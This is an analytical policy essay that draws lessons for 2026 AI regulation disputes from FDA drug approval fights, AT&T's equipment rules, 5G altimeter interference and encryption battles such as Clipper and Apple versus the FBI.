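The 1962 rules protected patients from useless drugs, but they also made people wait years for treatments that worked. In the 1980s, people with AIDS often could not expect to live that long. In March 1987, the FDA approved AZT, the first drug against HIV. That same month, activists in New York founded ACT UP, which demanded access to other drugs still in trials.

The FDA made a first concession that May with a rule letting companies give promising experimental drugs to seriously ill patients outside a trial. ACT UP thought this changed too little. On October 11, 1988, more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, and police arrested about 180 of them. Later that month, the agency published a plan for shorter trials of drugs for life-threatening diseases. The protest probably wasn't the only reason, because a deregulation task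 force under Vice President George Bush had been asking for much the same thing.

Activists also studied trial designs and argued with researchers about them until they got seats on the committees that ran federal AIDS trials, as the sociologist Steven Epstein describes in *Impure Science* (1996). This is closer to Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism than anything in the 2026 AI disputes, because the people most affected by the limit had information, standing and eventually a vote.

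From 1989, patients who could not join a trial of the drug ddI could get it while the trial was still running, an early form of what the FDA now calls expanded access. In December 1992 the FDA completed the accelerated approval rule, which lets a drug company win approval before showing that patients live longer or feel better. The company can use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as an immune cell count that is "reasonably likely to predict" a real benefit, and must then run further trials to confirm the benefit.

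Approving drugs based on a surrogate works only if the surrogate reliably predicts whether patients will benefit. In the Concorde trial, which reported in 1993, about 1,750 people with HIV but no symptoms took AZT either immediately or later. Immediate treatment raised their immune cell counts but did not help them live longer. The amount of virus in the blood proved a much better guide, and accelerated approval helped bring effective HIV drugs to patients quickly in the mid-1990s. Some activists had become more cautious by then. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which former ACT UP members had founded, asked the FDA to require a larger trial before approving the HIV drug saquinavir, and other activists were furious.

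The later results for cancer drugs are mixed. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had given accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, trials had shown that 20 of the 46 (43 percent) helped patients live longer or better. The FDA had converted 29 (63 percent) to regular approval, some without such evidence and often based on another surrogate. A few trials were still running, and a missing result doesn't prove that a drug is useless, but the promise to check later is clearly weaker in practice than on paper.

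### Elevidys, July 2025

Sarepta Therapeutics is a good example of that weakness. The company makes drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that affects boys. According to WBUR's *Cambridge-based gene therapy maker Sarepta tells FDA it won't halt shipments* (2025), the FDA had approved three of these drugs since 2016, and nobody had confirmed that any of them worked. Its fourth, Elevidys, is a one-time gene therapy.

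The FDA first approved Elevidys in 2023 for four- and five-year-olds who could still walk. A year later it extended approval to older patients and to those who could not walk, with full approval for patients who could walk and accelerated approval for the others. BioPharma Dive notes that the trials had not proved a significant improvement in movement, and that a senior official overruled FDA staff both times.

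In the first half of 2025, two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure after taking Sarepta's gene therapy Elevidys, and the company stopped shipping it for such patients. A 51-year-old man then died in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy that used the same virus to carry the gene. Sarepta told the FDA about his death on July 3, but the public didn't learn of it until July 17. The next day, the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys and announced that "the company refused to do so."

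Sarepta replied that it saw no new danger for younger patients who could walk. It argued that their case was different because doctors set the dose by weight, so younger patients get less of the drug. BioSpace's *Sarepta Stands Ground Against HHS Request To Stop Elevidys Shipments* reports that Sarepta also called the request "informal" and said it had learned of it from the media, although the FDA said the two sides had met.

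Sarepta's legal position was quite strong. The FDA had needed two and a half years to force one drug off the market, and 232 days for another after Congress gave it more latitude. It could have ordered a recall, but pharmaphorum's *Sarepta resists as FDA seeks pause on Elevidys use* points out that Sarepta could have challenged the order in court, where the FDA would have had to prove its case. Sarepta gave in on Monday evening anyway. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, its chief executive said this was necessary for a "productive and positive working relationship" with the FDA.

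On July 28 the FDA changed its mind and recommended that shipments resume for patients who could walk, because it had concluded that the death of an eight-year-old in Brazil was unrelated to Elevidys. Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys, backing Duchenne gene therapy again* described this as puzzling, since the agency did not address the three deaths that had led to the pause. Vinay Prasad, who ran the FDA centre responsible, resigned that week, allegedly over Sarepta, according to The Medicine Maker. BioWorld reported that he returned about two weeks later.

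The FDA set the lasting limit through ordinary procedure. On November 14, the FDA (2025) ended the drug's approval for patients who cannot walk, added its most prominent type of warning about liver failure, and required Sarepta to follow 200 patients for at least a year. Sarepta had already stopped treating patients who cannot walk in June, and the FDA had asked for the same restriction on the day of the refusal. The public dispute was about patients who can walk, and it interrupted their shipments for about a week.

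The case is still open. Sarepta got permission to test Elevidys with an extra immune-suppressing drug in about 25 patients who cannot walk (Sarepta, 2025). In August 2026, it expected to enrol the last of them by the end of the year, have 12-week results in early 2027, and then discuss with the FDA whether to resume sales to this group (Sarepta, 2026). It earned $98.1 million from Elevidys in the second quarter of 2026, less than the pace it had called a minimum a year earlier. The company has lost most of its market value in two years, according to *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (Fidler, 2026).

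Two of Sarepta's older drugs are a better test of the FDA's resolve. Their confirmatory trial missed its main goal, which Sarepta blames partly on the Covid-19 pandemic. The company still applied for full approval, and the FDA has agreed to review the application.

### Why a request is usually enough

Companies almost always comply when the FDA asks informally, even though it could take months or years to force them. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has the best-known explanation. In *Reputation and Power* (2010) he argues that much of the FDA's power comes from what its audiences believe about it, including Congress, judges, doctors, patients and the companies themselves. They ask different things of an agency:

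- whether it gets results
- whether it protects people and keeps its word
- whether it has the expertise
- whether it follows proper procedure.

An agency may have to disappoint one audience to satisfy another. Carpenter also distinguishes the power to give orders from two less obvious kinds of power. The FDA is a gatekeeper, so a company that defies it will need its approval later. It also shapes how people think about drugs, because researchers and companies worldwide organize their work around concepts it helped define, such as the phases of a clinical trial.

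Kelsey's refusal greatly strengthened the FDA's reputation. It also gave officials a reason for caution. The victims of a bad drug can be identified, whereas people who die waiting for a good one usually don't know that the FDA played a part. Part of ACT UP's achievement was to make the people dying while they waited as visible as the victims of bad drugs.

Carpenter's account fits Sarepta's decision to give in well, because the company needed the FDA's approval for nearly everything it hoped to sell. On the day of the request, the FDA also halted several of Sarepta's trials and withdrew a designation that could have eased its later applications. But the FDA may have damaged its own reputation for expertise. It had known about the third death for two weeks and acted only once the news was public, and one Wall Street analyst saw signs of decisions "influenced more by social factors than by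 science".

The Commerce Department had similar power over Anthropic in June 2026, but much less to support it, because the department had no history of judging AI safeguards correctly. It may now have a reputation for toughness, but that is only part of the reputation Carpenter describes. It could most naturally earn the rest by publishing sound technical findings over time, but officials paused CAISI's public reports that summer.

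### User fees and deadlines

Carpenter also studied how deadlines affect a safety agency. Before 1992, the FDA often took more than two years to review a drug. Under that year's Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies pay a fee with each application, whether or not the drug is approved, and the FDA uses the money to hire reviewers. In return, the FDA committed to decide most standard applications within 12 months, which it later cut to 10, and urgent ones within six. Congress renews the arrangement every five years after the FDA negotiates the targets with industry, and those negotiations create an obvious risk of regulatory capture.

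Reviews became much faster, and approvals began to cluster just before the deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons. Very few drugs leave the market this way, so the estimate was imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.3 to about 28. FDA staff disputed the data. Carpenter and three colleagues returned to the question in 2012 and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before deadlines. They suggested that the rush cuts short the final discussions, when reviewers would normally settle their remaining doubts.

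Deadlines may still do more good than harm overall. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster reviews under the 1992 law saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe cost no more than about 56,000 years. People can reasonably dispute both estimates, but patients do benefit from getting a good drug a year earlier.

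A deadline for the government's answer would have helped Anthropic in June, because a drug company gets its answer before it starts selling. The 30-day window in the June executive order works more like the 60 days in the 1938 Act than like such a deadline, because the lab can go ahead if the government does nothing. Kelsey could stop the 60-day clock by calling an application incomplete. The order gives the government's testers no such power, so an official with doubts on day 30 has to persuade the lab or find another law to use.

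### What AI evaluation has and lacks

People who want an "FDA for AI" usually mean a licensing agency, but the FDA relies on methods that took decades to develop, and some of those methods exist for AI.

| In drug regulation | What AI has | What AI lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled trials in people before sale | Capability tests, long attempts to break safeguards, releases to a few partners first | A required trial design, and a result that would end a limited release |
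| Endpoints chosen in advance | Benchmark scores and a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks | An agreed measure of harm, and an agreed level that is too high |
| An agency that licenses each product | Government testers in the US and Britain, and a classified capability threshold | A statute that lets an agency approve or refuse a model, with published reasons and an appeal |
| Duties after approval | Incident reports under California law | Required follow-up studies |

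AI evaluation is ahead of drug testing in how quickly tests can be repeated. A tester who finds a jailbreak can try it on several other models the same day, while a drug trial takes years. A lab can also switch off a closed model, while doctors can't remove a gene therapy from a patient who has received it.

Endpoints are the most serious gap. A benchmark score for hacking ability is a surrogate, like an immune cell count. It may predict real harm, but somebody has to check. Drug researchers could follow patients and discover that the cell count was misleading. Following up a jailbreak is much harder, because attackers don't report their results and may have used other tools besides the model. AI safeguards also have opponents. A drug's side effects are the same whether or not anyone is looking for them, but a safeguard that has survived thousands of hours of testing can fail the next week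 because someone thought of a new attack.

The analogy is also weak on consent. ACT UP's strongest argument was that dying patients should be allowed to take risks with their own bodies, and Sarepta said something similar about families and their doctors. A Fable 5 subscriber can't make that argument, since the victim of a cyberattack is usually someone else. The nearest equivalent to ACT UP's patients might be the people who defend hospitals and water systems from hackers, because they lose a useful tool when the government holds back a model. But they would also be accepting a risk for everyone else, so they have a claim to be heard but not to make the decision.

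A licensing agency still wouldn't have to wait for perfect endpoints. Kelsey had very little to go on by modern standards. The 1938 Act did not say which tests proved a drug safe, and nobody routinely tested drugs for harm to a fetus. But Merrell had to provide the evidence, Kelsey could explain what was missing, and the company could try again. When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, he also put the burden on the company but didn't explain what evidence would satisfy him.

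## What do standoffs over telecommunications show?

From the 1940s to the 1970s, the telephone company AT&T told American regulators that other companies' equipment would harm its network. For most of that time nobody had defined the harm precisely, so manufacturers could not prove their products safe. The dispute ended only after the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) specified what counted as harm and how to test for it.

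### The Hush-A-Phone and the Carterfone

AT&T ran the country's long-distance service and the local service for more than 80 percent of telephones. Its subsidiary Western Electric made nearly all the equipment. The terms of service AT&T filed with the FCC, called tariffs, banned customers from attaching any device "not furnished by the telephone company", and AT&T could cut off anyone who did.

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby couldn't overhear the call. Its maker, which had sold more than 125,000 since 1921, complained to the FCC in 1948 after AT&T told sellers and users that the tariffs forbade it. AT&T's only claim of physical harm was that the clumsy cup might leave more phones off the hook, which the FCC dismissed as "largely conjectural". But in December 1955 the FCC upheld the ban because a caller using the cup could sound faint and distorted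 to the person at the other end.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956), Judge David Bazelon noted that callers can muffle their voices as well by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece as by using a Hush-a-Phone, and that this affects only the two people talking. He held that customers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". He also thought it unfair that AT&T could sell equipment until the FCC stopped it, while a competitor had to wait for permission.

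The FCC then told AT&T to allow any device that did not harm its network, its staff or the public. AT&T rewrote its tariff but still banned equipment that linked the network to a customer's own communications system. This ban covered the Carterfone, which the Texas inventor Thomas Carter had sold since 1959. When an operator placed a telephone handset in its cradle, the Carterfone let the caller talk to someone on a two-way radio. Carter sued AT&T under antitrust law, and the court sent the tariff question to the FCC.

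AT&T argued that it needed absolute control over every part of the telephone system because it was responsible for the whole. It said outside suppliers would divide that responsibility and resist improvements that made their own products obsolete. According to the economic historian Peter Temin, the FCC wanted AT&T to explain exactly how the Carterfone would damage the network, not just how it might inconvenience its users. An FCC hearing examiner found the device harmless. The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) struck down AT&T's entire ban on outside devices because it covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones. The decision still allowed AT&T to block devices that caused actual harm and to propose technical standards.

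### AT&T's protective boxes

AT&T chose a different remedy, a tariff filed in October 1968 that let customers connect other companies' equipment only through a protective box, which AT&T supplied and installed at the customer's expense. The FCC let the tariff take effect without approving it. By July 1978 customers were using 160,000 of these boxes, according to History of Computer Communications' *CPE Certification and Computer Inquiry II*.

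AT&T was right that there was a danger. The National Academy of Sciences' *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970) concluded that uncontrolled connection would harm the network. It also found that engineers could specify the harm precisely, and that either the boxes or a properly enforced certification programme would prevent it. The panel behind the report included people from AT&T and its laboratories, but also from computer and equipment companies.

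Evidence of actual damage was much weaker. State regulators studied 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' equipment and reported in April 1973 that the equipment had made telephone service worse. They had a stake in the answer, because profits from AT&T's equipment helped keep local telephone rates low. Five weeks later, the FCC reviewed the data and found no "statistically meaningful differences" between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own.

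*Litton Systems, Inc. v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1983), a Second Circuit appeal in an antitrust case that a competitor had won, quotes an internal AT&T report from 1971. Its author complained of a "credibility gap" because telephone companies found it "virtually impossible to cite cases of harm". In 1968, an AT&T task force had called the box requirement a "redundant, artificial and economic barrier" to customers who wanted to buy their own equipment. Litton also described two Atlanta hotels with the same brand of switchboard. The one that leased its switchboard from AT&T didn't need a box, but the one that bought directly from the manufacturer did.

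The jury found that AT&T had opposed certification in bad faith and awarded Litton $92 million, which antitrust law tripled. AT&T countered that it had feared antitrust trouble if it certified its competitors' products itself, that several state commissions had supported the boxes, and that Litton had business problems of its own, including a bribery scandal. The appeals judges had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Litton.

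Judge Harold Greene of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia formed a similar view in the government's own antitrust case, *United States v. American Tel. & Tel. Co* (1981). Before AT&T had presented its defence, he wrote that the government's evidence showed the company had resisted change out of concern for its revenues and had never found empirical support for the boxes. Greene accepted that inferior equipment might harm the network, but nobody had shown him that the harm was substantial enough to justify the boxes.

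### How a test ended the dispute

In November 1975 the FCC adopted a registration programme, known as Part 68 after its place in the FCC's rules. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68* (2000) lists the four harms it was meant to prevent:

- electrical hazards to telephone company staff
- damage to telephone company equipment
- malfunctions in billing equipment
- worse service for anyone other than the device's user and the other party to the call.

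The last item settled the Hush-A-Phone argument, because a muffled voice bothers only the people on the call. Part 68 regulated the quality of a device only if poor quality would harm the network.

A manufacturer had to show that a model of equipment met the technical criteria, and telephone companies then had to let customers plug it in without a box. The procedures and specifications filled 112 pages. AT&T had to register its own equipment too, although the FCC exempted almost everything already in use.

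Telephone companies and state regulators challenged the programme in court. They argued that customers would buy equipment elsewhere and that household rates would have to rise to make up for the lost revenue. In one estimate, the state regulators' association put the cost to consumers at $360 million to $740 million a year by 1980. In the Fourth Circuit's *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), two of the three judges upheld the programme. The third complained that the FCC had not studied the effect on household rates. The complaint was reasonable, but a test for network damage cannot determine who should pay for cheap household service.

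The test ended the argument about safety because it settled whether each device was safe without anyone having to trust AT&T or the manufacturer. Before the test, AT&T treated any connection it didn't control as harmful by definition, and no evidence about a particular device could refute that. AT&T's expertise still counted, since the FCC based the first criteria largely on the telephone companies' internal standards. But AT&T no longer decided which of its competitors could sell, and it had much less to gain by raising doubts about them.

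The FCC could not revise these rules fast enough to keep up with new technology, so it had to grant waivers for products such as DSL internet equipment. In 2000 it proposed letting industry standards bodies set the criteria, with a right of appeal to the FCC.

### The FBI's punch list

Industry was already writing the standard in another dispute, over wiretaps. Mobile phones and features such as call forwarding had made wiretapping harder, and the FBI gave Congress 183 examples of authorized surveillance that it could not fully carry out. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, or CALEA, required telephone companies to build in the ability to intercept calls and to supply "call-identifying information". Disputes over encrypted messages are separate.

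The D.C. Circuit's *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000) explains who sets technical standards under CALEA. The industry writes the standard in consultation with law enforcement, which may not dictate how anyone designs a network. A company that meets the standard complies with the law, and violations of the law can bring fines of up to $10,000 a day. Any government agency or other person who thinks the standard is "deficient" can petition the FCC to set requirements. The FCC must then use cost-effective methods, protect privacy and keep costs low for household customers.

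The industry spent two years on its standard and negotiated extensively with the FBI, but both the FBI and privacy advocates challenged the result. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a privacy group, objected that police would learn which antenna a mobile phone was using at the start and end of each call. The Justice Department and the FBI wanted nine more capabilities, known as the FBI's "punch list".

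In 1999 the FCC kept the antenna requirement, added four items from the punch list in full and two in part, and rejected three. One of the four was a list of every digit a person dialled after a call connected. Police wanted this because people using calling cards connect to the card service first and then dial the number they want to reach, but people also enter bank account numbers and voicemail passwords after a call connects.

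The FCC estimated that the industry's standard would cost $916 million and the punch list $414 million. It based these figures on five software suppliers' forecasts of their own revenue. Other estimates for the standard alone went as high as $4 billion. The FCC called the extra cost of each item "not so exorbitant". Its lawyer answered "I suppose it is a line-drawing exercise" when the judges asked whether an increase of 90 percent would have been too much.

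On August 15, 2000, the D.C. Circuit struck down all four additions. It found that the FCC had not explained what was deficient in the industry's definitions, how it had judged cost-effectiveness, or how it would protect the privacy of the dialled digits. The court upheld the antenna requirement, which the FCC had explained properly. In 2002 the FCC required all four items again with a fuller explanation, so the FBI got most of what it wanted. The procedure forced the FCC to give reasons but did not stop the government from imposing a stricter rule.

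The June 2026 executive order has nothing similar. A lab that thinks the NSA has set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" in the wrong place cannot petition an independent body to review it.

### 5G and aircraft altimeters

By 2021 the modern AT&T, which descends from one of the old Bell companies, was on the other side of an argument about interference. AT&T and Verizon were about to start 5G service on frequencies known as the C-band, and the aviation industry said their signals could endanger aircraft.

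A radio altimeter measures a plane's height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, and automatic landing systems depend on it in poor visibility. Altimeters use the band from 4.2 to 4.4 gigahertz. In 2020 the FCC opened 3.7 to 3.98 gigahertz to 5G, with a power limit of 1,640 watts per megahertz in urban areas and twice that in rural ones. It concluded that the 220-megahertz gap between the two bands was wide enough to protect altimeters. In a study published that October, the aviation standards body RTCA predicted harmful interference, partly because some altimeters pick up strong signals from outside their band.

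The wireless industry replied that about 40 countries already used the C-band without reported problems. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew of no proven case of interference abroad, but it noted that some countries used lower power or kept antennas away from runways. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses radio spectrum, the FAA decides whether a plane may land, and neither agency could overrule the other. The carriers and other bidders had paid about $81 billion for the licenses.

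- November 4, 2021: AT&T and Verizon postponed their launch from December 5 to January 5, two days after an FAA warning about possible interference.
- November 24: They offered to lower their power for six months, with stricter limits near airports.
- December 7: The FAA issued orders that would prohibit certain low-visibility landings wherever it found a risk of interference.
- December 31: Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg and the head of the FAA asked for a further delay of up to two weeks. The carriers refused on January 2 and agreed the next day.
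- January 17, 2022: Airline chief executives warned of "catastrophic" disruption and asked the carriers to keep 5G about two miles away from affected runways.
- January 18: The carriers agreed to leave some towers near airports switched off, and they launched the rest of the service the next day.

Some foreign airlines cancelled flights anyway. But the FAA was already checking altimeters model by model, and by the end of January 2022 it had cleared about 90 percent of the US commercial fleet for low-visibility landings at most airports with 5G. In June the wireless carriers agreed to keep some limits until July 2023, while airlines added filters or replaced altimeters.

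The lasting rule applied to the planes. In May 2023 the FAA required airliners to have altimeters that could tolerate a specified level of interference. Starting July 1, it barred planes without them from certain low-visibility landings. The wireless carriers also promised to keep some limits on their signals near 188 airports until 2028. In January the FAA had estimated that about 1,000 planes would need work, at a cost of $26 million. Airlines' estimates, which covered more of the refitting, were in the hundreds of millions.

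Even the higher figure is small compared with the $81 billion the licenses sold for. The FCC had arranged for the winning bidders to pay satellite companies up to $9.7 billion to clear the band early, but nobody had arranged to pay for altimeters. No crash followed the launch, but the limits near airports were in place from the first day, so we can't tell from this whether the FCC or the FAA was right about the original risk. The voluntary limits probably held because the carriers could still run most of their network and knew what work had to happen before the limits ended.

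### Do the same problems appear in AI?

AT&T's conduct suggests checking whether a company that gives a safety reason for a limit gains from the limit, follows the same rule itself, and accepts a neutral test. Anthropic does fairly well on the first two in the February dispute. Its restrictions applied to its own model, and it lost the Pentagon's business by insisting on them, although they may also have appealed to cautious customers. A lab would look much more like AT&T if it called its competitors' models too dangerous to sell and then opposed an outside test of them. Amazon, which gave the warning in June, had little to gain from a shutdown because it had invested in Anthropic.

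Governments can fail these checks too. The Pentagon excluded only Anthropic, although the Pentagon's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than similar models. This resembles AT&T's treatment of the two Atlanta hotels.

A company with a suspicious motive can still make a true safety claim. AT&T wanted to protect its revenue, but it was right that uncontrolled connection could harm the network. The National Academy of Sciences panel could assess that harm separately from AT&T's motive because engineers can measure voltage. The danger of a jailbreak is much harder to measure, so an AI version of Part 68 would need more judgment and more frequent revision. Still, the FCC's use of telephone companies' internal standards suggests that Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks could be a reasonable starting point, even though it comes from the industry.

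The C-band dispute also shows that a company can have one agency's permission and still face another's objection. AT&T and Verizon held FCC licenses, and Anthropic had let government testers examine Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. But the FCC and the FAA argued largely in public, and the FAA announced which altimeters it had cleared, so the companies could see how the limits would end. In June 2026, by Anthropic's account, the Commerce Department's testers and its export office disagreed about Fable 5, but the department published neither office's findings. The Transportation Secretary could not overrule the FCC, an independent agency, whereas both Commerce offices reported to Lutnick, who could have settled any disagreement before he sent the letter.

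## What do standoffs over encryption show?

Governments and technology companies have fought since the early 1990s over who should be able to read private messages. No measurement can settle that question, whereas engineers could measure whether a device damaged the telephone network. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. It keeps out thieves and foreign spies, but also police officers with a warrant. Governments have responded by asking companies to keep a way to unscramble the data, and for years the United States also restricted the export of strong encryption.

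### The Clipper chip, 1993 to 1996

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged in between a telephone and its handset to encrypt calls. US officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) reports that the National Security Agency hurriedly designed replacement encryption for the device, and that the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it by promising to buy many of the new devices, which sold for over $1,000 each. Blaze was a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time.

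The replacement was the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced on April 16, 1993. It relied on key escrow, meaning that someone other than the user keeps a copy of the key. Each chip had its own key, and two agencies would each hold half of a copy of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent an extra block of data containing its serial number and the key for that call, which was encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with a court order could record the call, find the serial number and take it to the two agencies. The two halves together would unlock the key for the call.

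The scheme was voluntary. Under the White House directive *Public Encryption Management* (1993), the Attorney General would "request" that manufacturers install the chip. When asked whether the administration would restrict other encryption by law if the chip failed, officials called this a "fundamental policy question" for a later review. They could also put pressure on companies less publicly, through export controls. The law treated encryption as a munition, so companies needed a license to sell strong encryption products abroad, and officials expected to grant licenses for Clipper devices.

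Critics asked why criminals would use encryption that the government had announced it could read, and who would protect the stored keys from theft. They also distrusted the chip's encryption method because the NSA had designed it in secret.

Then Blaze found a flaw. The NSA had given him a card with a related chip and agreed that he could publish what he learned. The chips would not decrypt anything until they received a valid-looking access block, but the check on that block was only 16 bits long, so it had just 65,536 possible values. A user could try blocks until the other chip accepted one that was useless to the police, and so use the government's strong encryption without giving the government access.

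The government's reply, NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, conceded that its researchers had known users could defeat the access feature. It pointed out that the flaw didn't expose anyone's calls, and that 28 minutes, Blaze's own figure, was too long for setting up a phone call. It added that anyone trying to avoid wiretaps would choose something simpler, such as a product without escrow. This answered Blaze fairly, but it also supported the critics' first objection.

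The government adopted the scheme as a voluntary federal standard in February 1994, so this dispute did produce a standard. Hardly anyone wanted it, and only AT&T ever made a full product. By July the administration was already backing away from it, according to MIT OpenCourseWare (2005).

*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council report by a committee of 16 experts, recommended that no law bar any form of encryption within the United States and that the government gradually relax export controls. The committee accepted that encryption would hamper some criminal investigations, but judged that wider use would do more good than harm, partly because encryption also prevents crime and espionage. Officials had often relied on classified information in the debate, but the 13 committee members with security clearances concluded that the country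 could debate the policy reasonably well without that information.

The EFF, a digital rights group, says the Clipper proposal was dead by 1996, though the government promoted similar schemes under the name "key recovery" for a few more years. Blaze thinks escrow would have failed even without the flaw he found, because software was making encryption almost free and Clipper required an expensive chip. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists the usual explanations for escrow's failure as court challenges, disagreement within the government, industry's fear of losing foreign sales, and growing public knowledge of cryptography.

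Police could still gather evidence through wiretaps. Blaze cites an official count for 2010 in which investigators met encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and the encryption never stopped them from getting the evidence. That count covers only intercepted communications, not the locked phones that the FBI complained about a few years later.

### Export controls and code as speech

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, without asking the government for permission. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet, and federal prosecutors in California spent about three years investigating whether he had exported a munition without a license. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book in 1995, because the export rules did not cover books and a reader abroad could scan the pages. In January 1996 prosecutors closed the case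 without charges or an explanation.

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish an encryption program he had written, and it told him he did. He sued in 1995. The next year, a trial judge held that source code is speech, which the First Amendment protects. In May 1999, a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed, two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, so the rules required scientists to get a license before publishing. It found that officials had almost unlimited discretion over those licenses, with no firm deadlines and too little court review. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for making computers do things.

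The full court then withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the Commerce Department, which had taken over the rules from the State Department, relaxed them in January 2000. Companies could now export ordinary retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review, and people could post source code publicly if they notified the government. Bernstein's case ended in 2003 without a decision on the new rules, so its best-known ruling is not a binding precedent. But another appeals court held in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code.

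The relaxation gave companies a public, general and lasting standard. Business pressure probably contributed as much to the relaxation as the Bernstein case did. American companies were losing foreign customers, and Congress was considering a bill to force the change.

The old rules also depended on a key length that went out of date. A longer key is harder to guess because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys.

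| Key length | Possible keys | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | About 1.1 trillion | Companies could easily export software with keys this short, but in 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days |
| 56 bits | About 72 quadrillion | The National Research Council recommended easy export in 1996, and two years later the EFF broke one in 56 hours |
| 80 bits | About 1.2 septillion | The Clipper chip used keys this long, with the government holding a way in |

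A fixed capability threshold for AI models could also become outdated quickly. Unless the government revises it often, it will soon cover models that everyone has.

Bernstein's argument would not easily defeat export controls on AI, because it protects people who publish something that others can read. Customers of a closed model like Fable 5 receive answers, not code. Even published weights are billions of numbers that express no idea a reader could follow. The 1999 majority stressed that much software is not expressive. The rest of its reasoning, about unlimited discretion and missing deadlines, fits the June 2026 export-control directive rather well. But a lab could rely on that reasoning only after showing that the directive restricted speech.

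Controls on closed frontier models could also work better than encryption controls, which failed in practice. Anyone could copy PGP onto a disk, and foreign mathematicians knew the same methods. A frontier model takes enormous computing power to train, and a closed one stays on the lab's servers, so a government can keep it from foreigners until a foreign lab builds something similar. The National Research Council supported keeping some encryption controls for a comparable reason, to "buy time" for security agencies to adjust.

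It also found that export controls had made products with strong encryption harder to get domestically. Some of the damage outlasted the rules. In 2015, researchers discovered that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the weak keys of the 1990s.

### Apple and the FBI, February to March 2016

On December 2, 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used for work. The FBI had a warrant and the consent of the phone's owner, the county government, but not the passcode. The phone forced longer and longer waits between guesses, and might erase its data after ten wrong ones.

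On February 16, 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would switch off both protections and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. The software would not change the encryption itself. An iPhone takes about 80 milliseconds to check a guess, so with the protections off, the FBI could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes.

The judge relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions. In 1977 the Supreme Court had used it to make a telephone company help with a surveillance order. The Court based that decision on how closely the company was connected to the case, whether the burden on it was reasonable and whether the government needed its help.

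Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, refused the same day in a public letter to customers. Apple had already given the FBI data it held, but Cook argued that the new software would amount to a master key for other iPhones. The FBI replied that it wanted to open one phone and that Apple could keep the software. Cook had reason to doubt that the requests would stop there, since Manhattan's district attorney said his office had 175 locked Apple devices. In court, Apple also argued that Congress had never given judges this power and, extending the argument from Bernstein's case, that forcing its engineers to write code was compelled speech.

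The Justice Department asked to cancel the hearing on March 21, the day before it was due, because someone outside the government had shown the FBI another way into the phone. A week later it reported success and dropped the case. No court had ruled on Apple's objections to the order, which left several questions open:

- whether the All Writs Act allows a court to make a company create software that does not exist
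- whether CALEA, the 1994 wiretap law, rules out such orders by limiting what the government may demand of companies
- whether compelled code is compelled speech
- whether a judge should count the burden of one request or of the hundreds likely to follow.

A judge in Brooklyn had refused a similar request on February 29, in a drug case, but that ruling did not bind other courts. Two senators then drafted a bill that would have required companies to decrypt data under a court order. The bill never came to a vote, so it set no standard.

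In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that an FBI unit had begun asking outside vendors for help opening the phone only around the time the government went to court, although one vendor was already most of the way to a solution. One official was frustrated when that solution ended the lawsuit. The inspector general did not find that the FBI had lied about its abilities. But at least some officials seem to have wanted a legal precedent as well as access to the phone, and they lost the chance to set that precedent when the FBI opened the phone.

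### Apple and the United Kingdom, 2025 to 2026

Britain had already settled in law who decides. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the Home Secretary can give a company a "technical capability notice", which requires it to be able to help with warrants and may require it to remove encryption it has applied. She must first consult the company, consider cost and technical feasibility, and judge the notice necessary and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a senior judge, must then approve it. The company must comply and may not reveal that the notice exists. The notice lapses after two years unless she renews or extends it.

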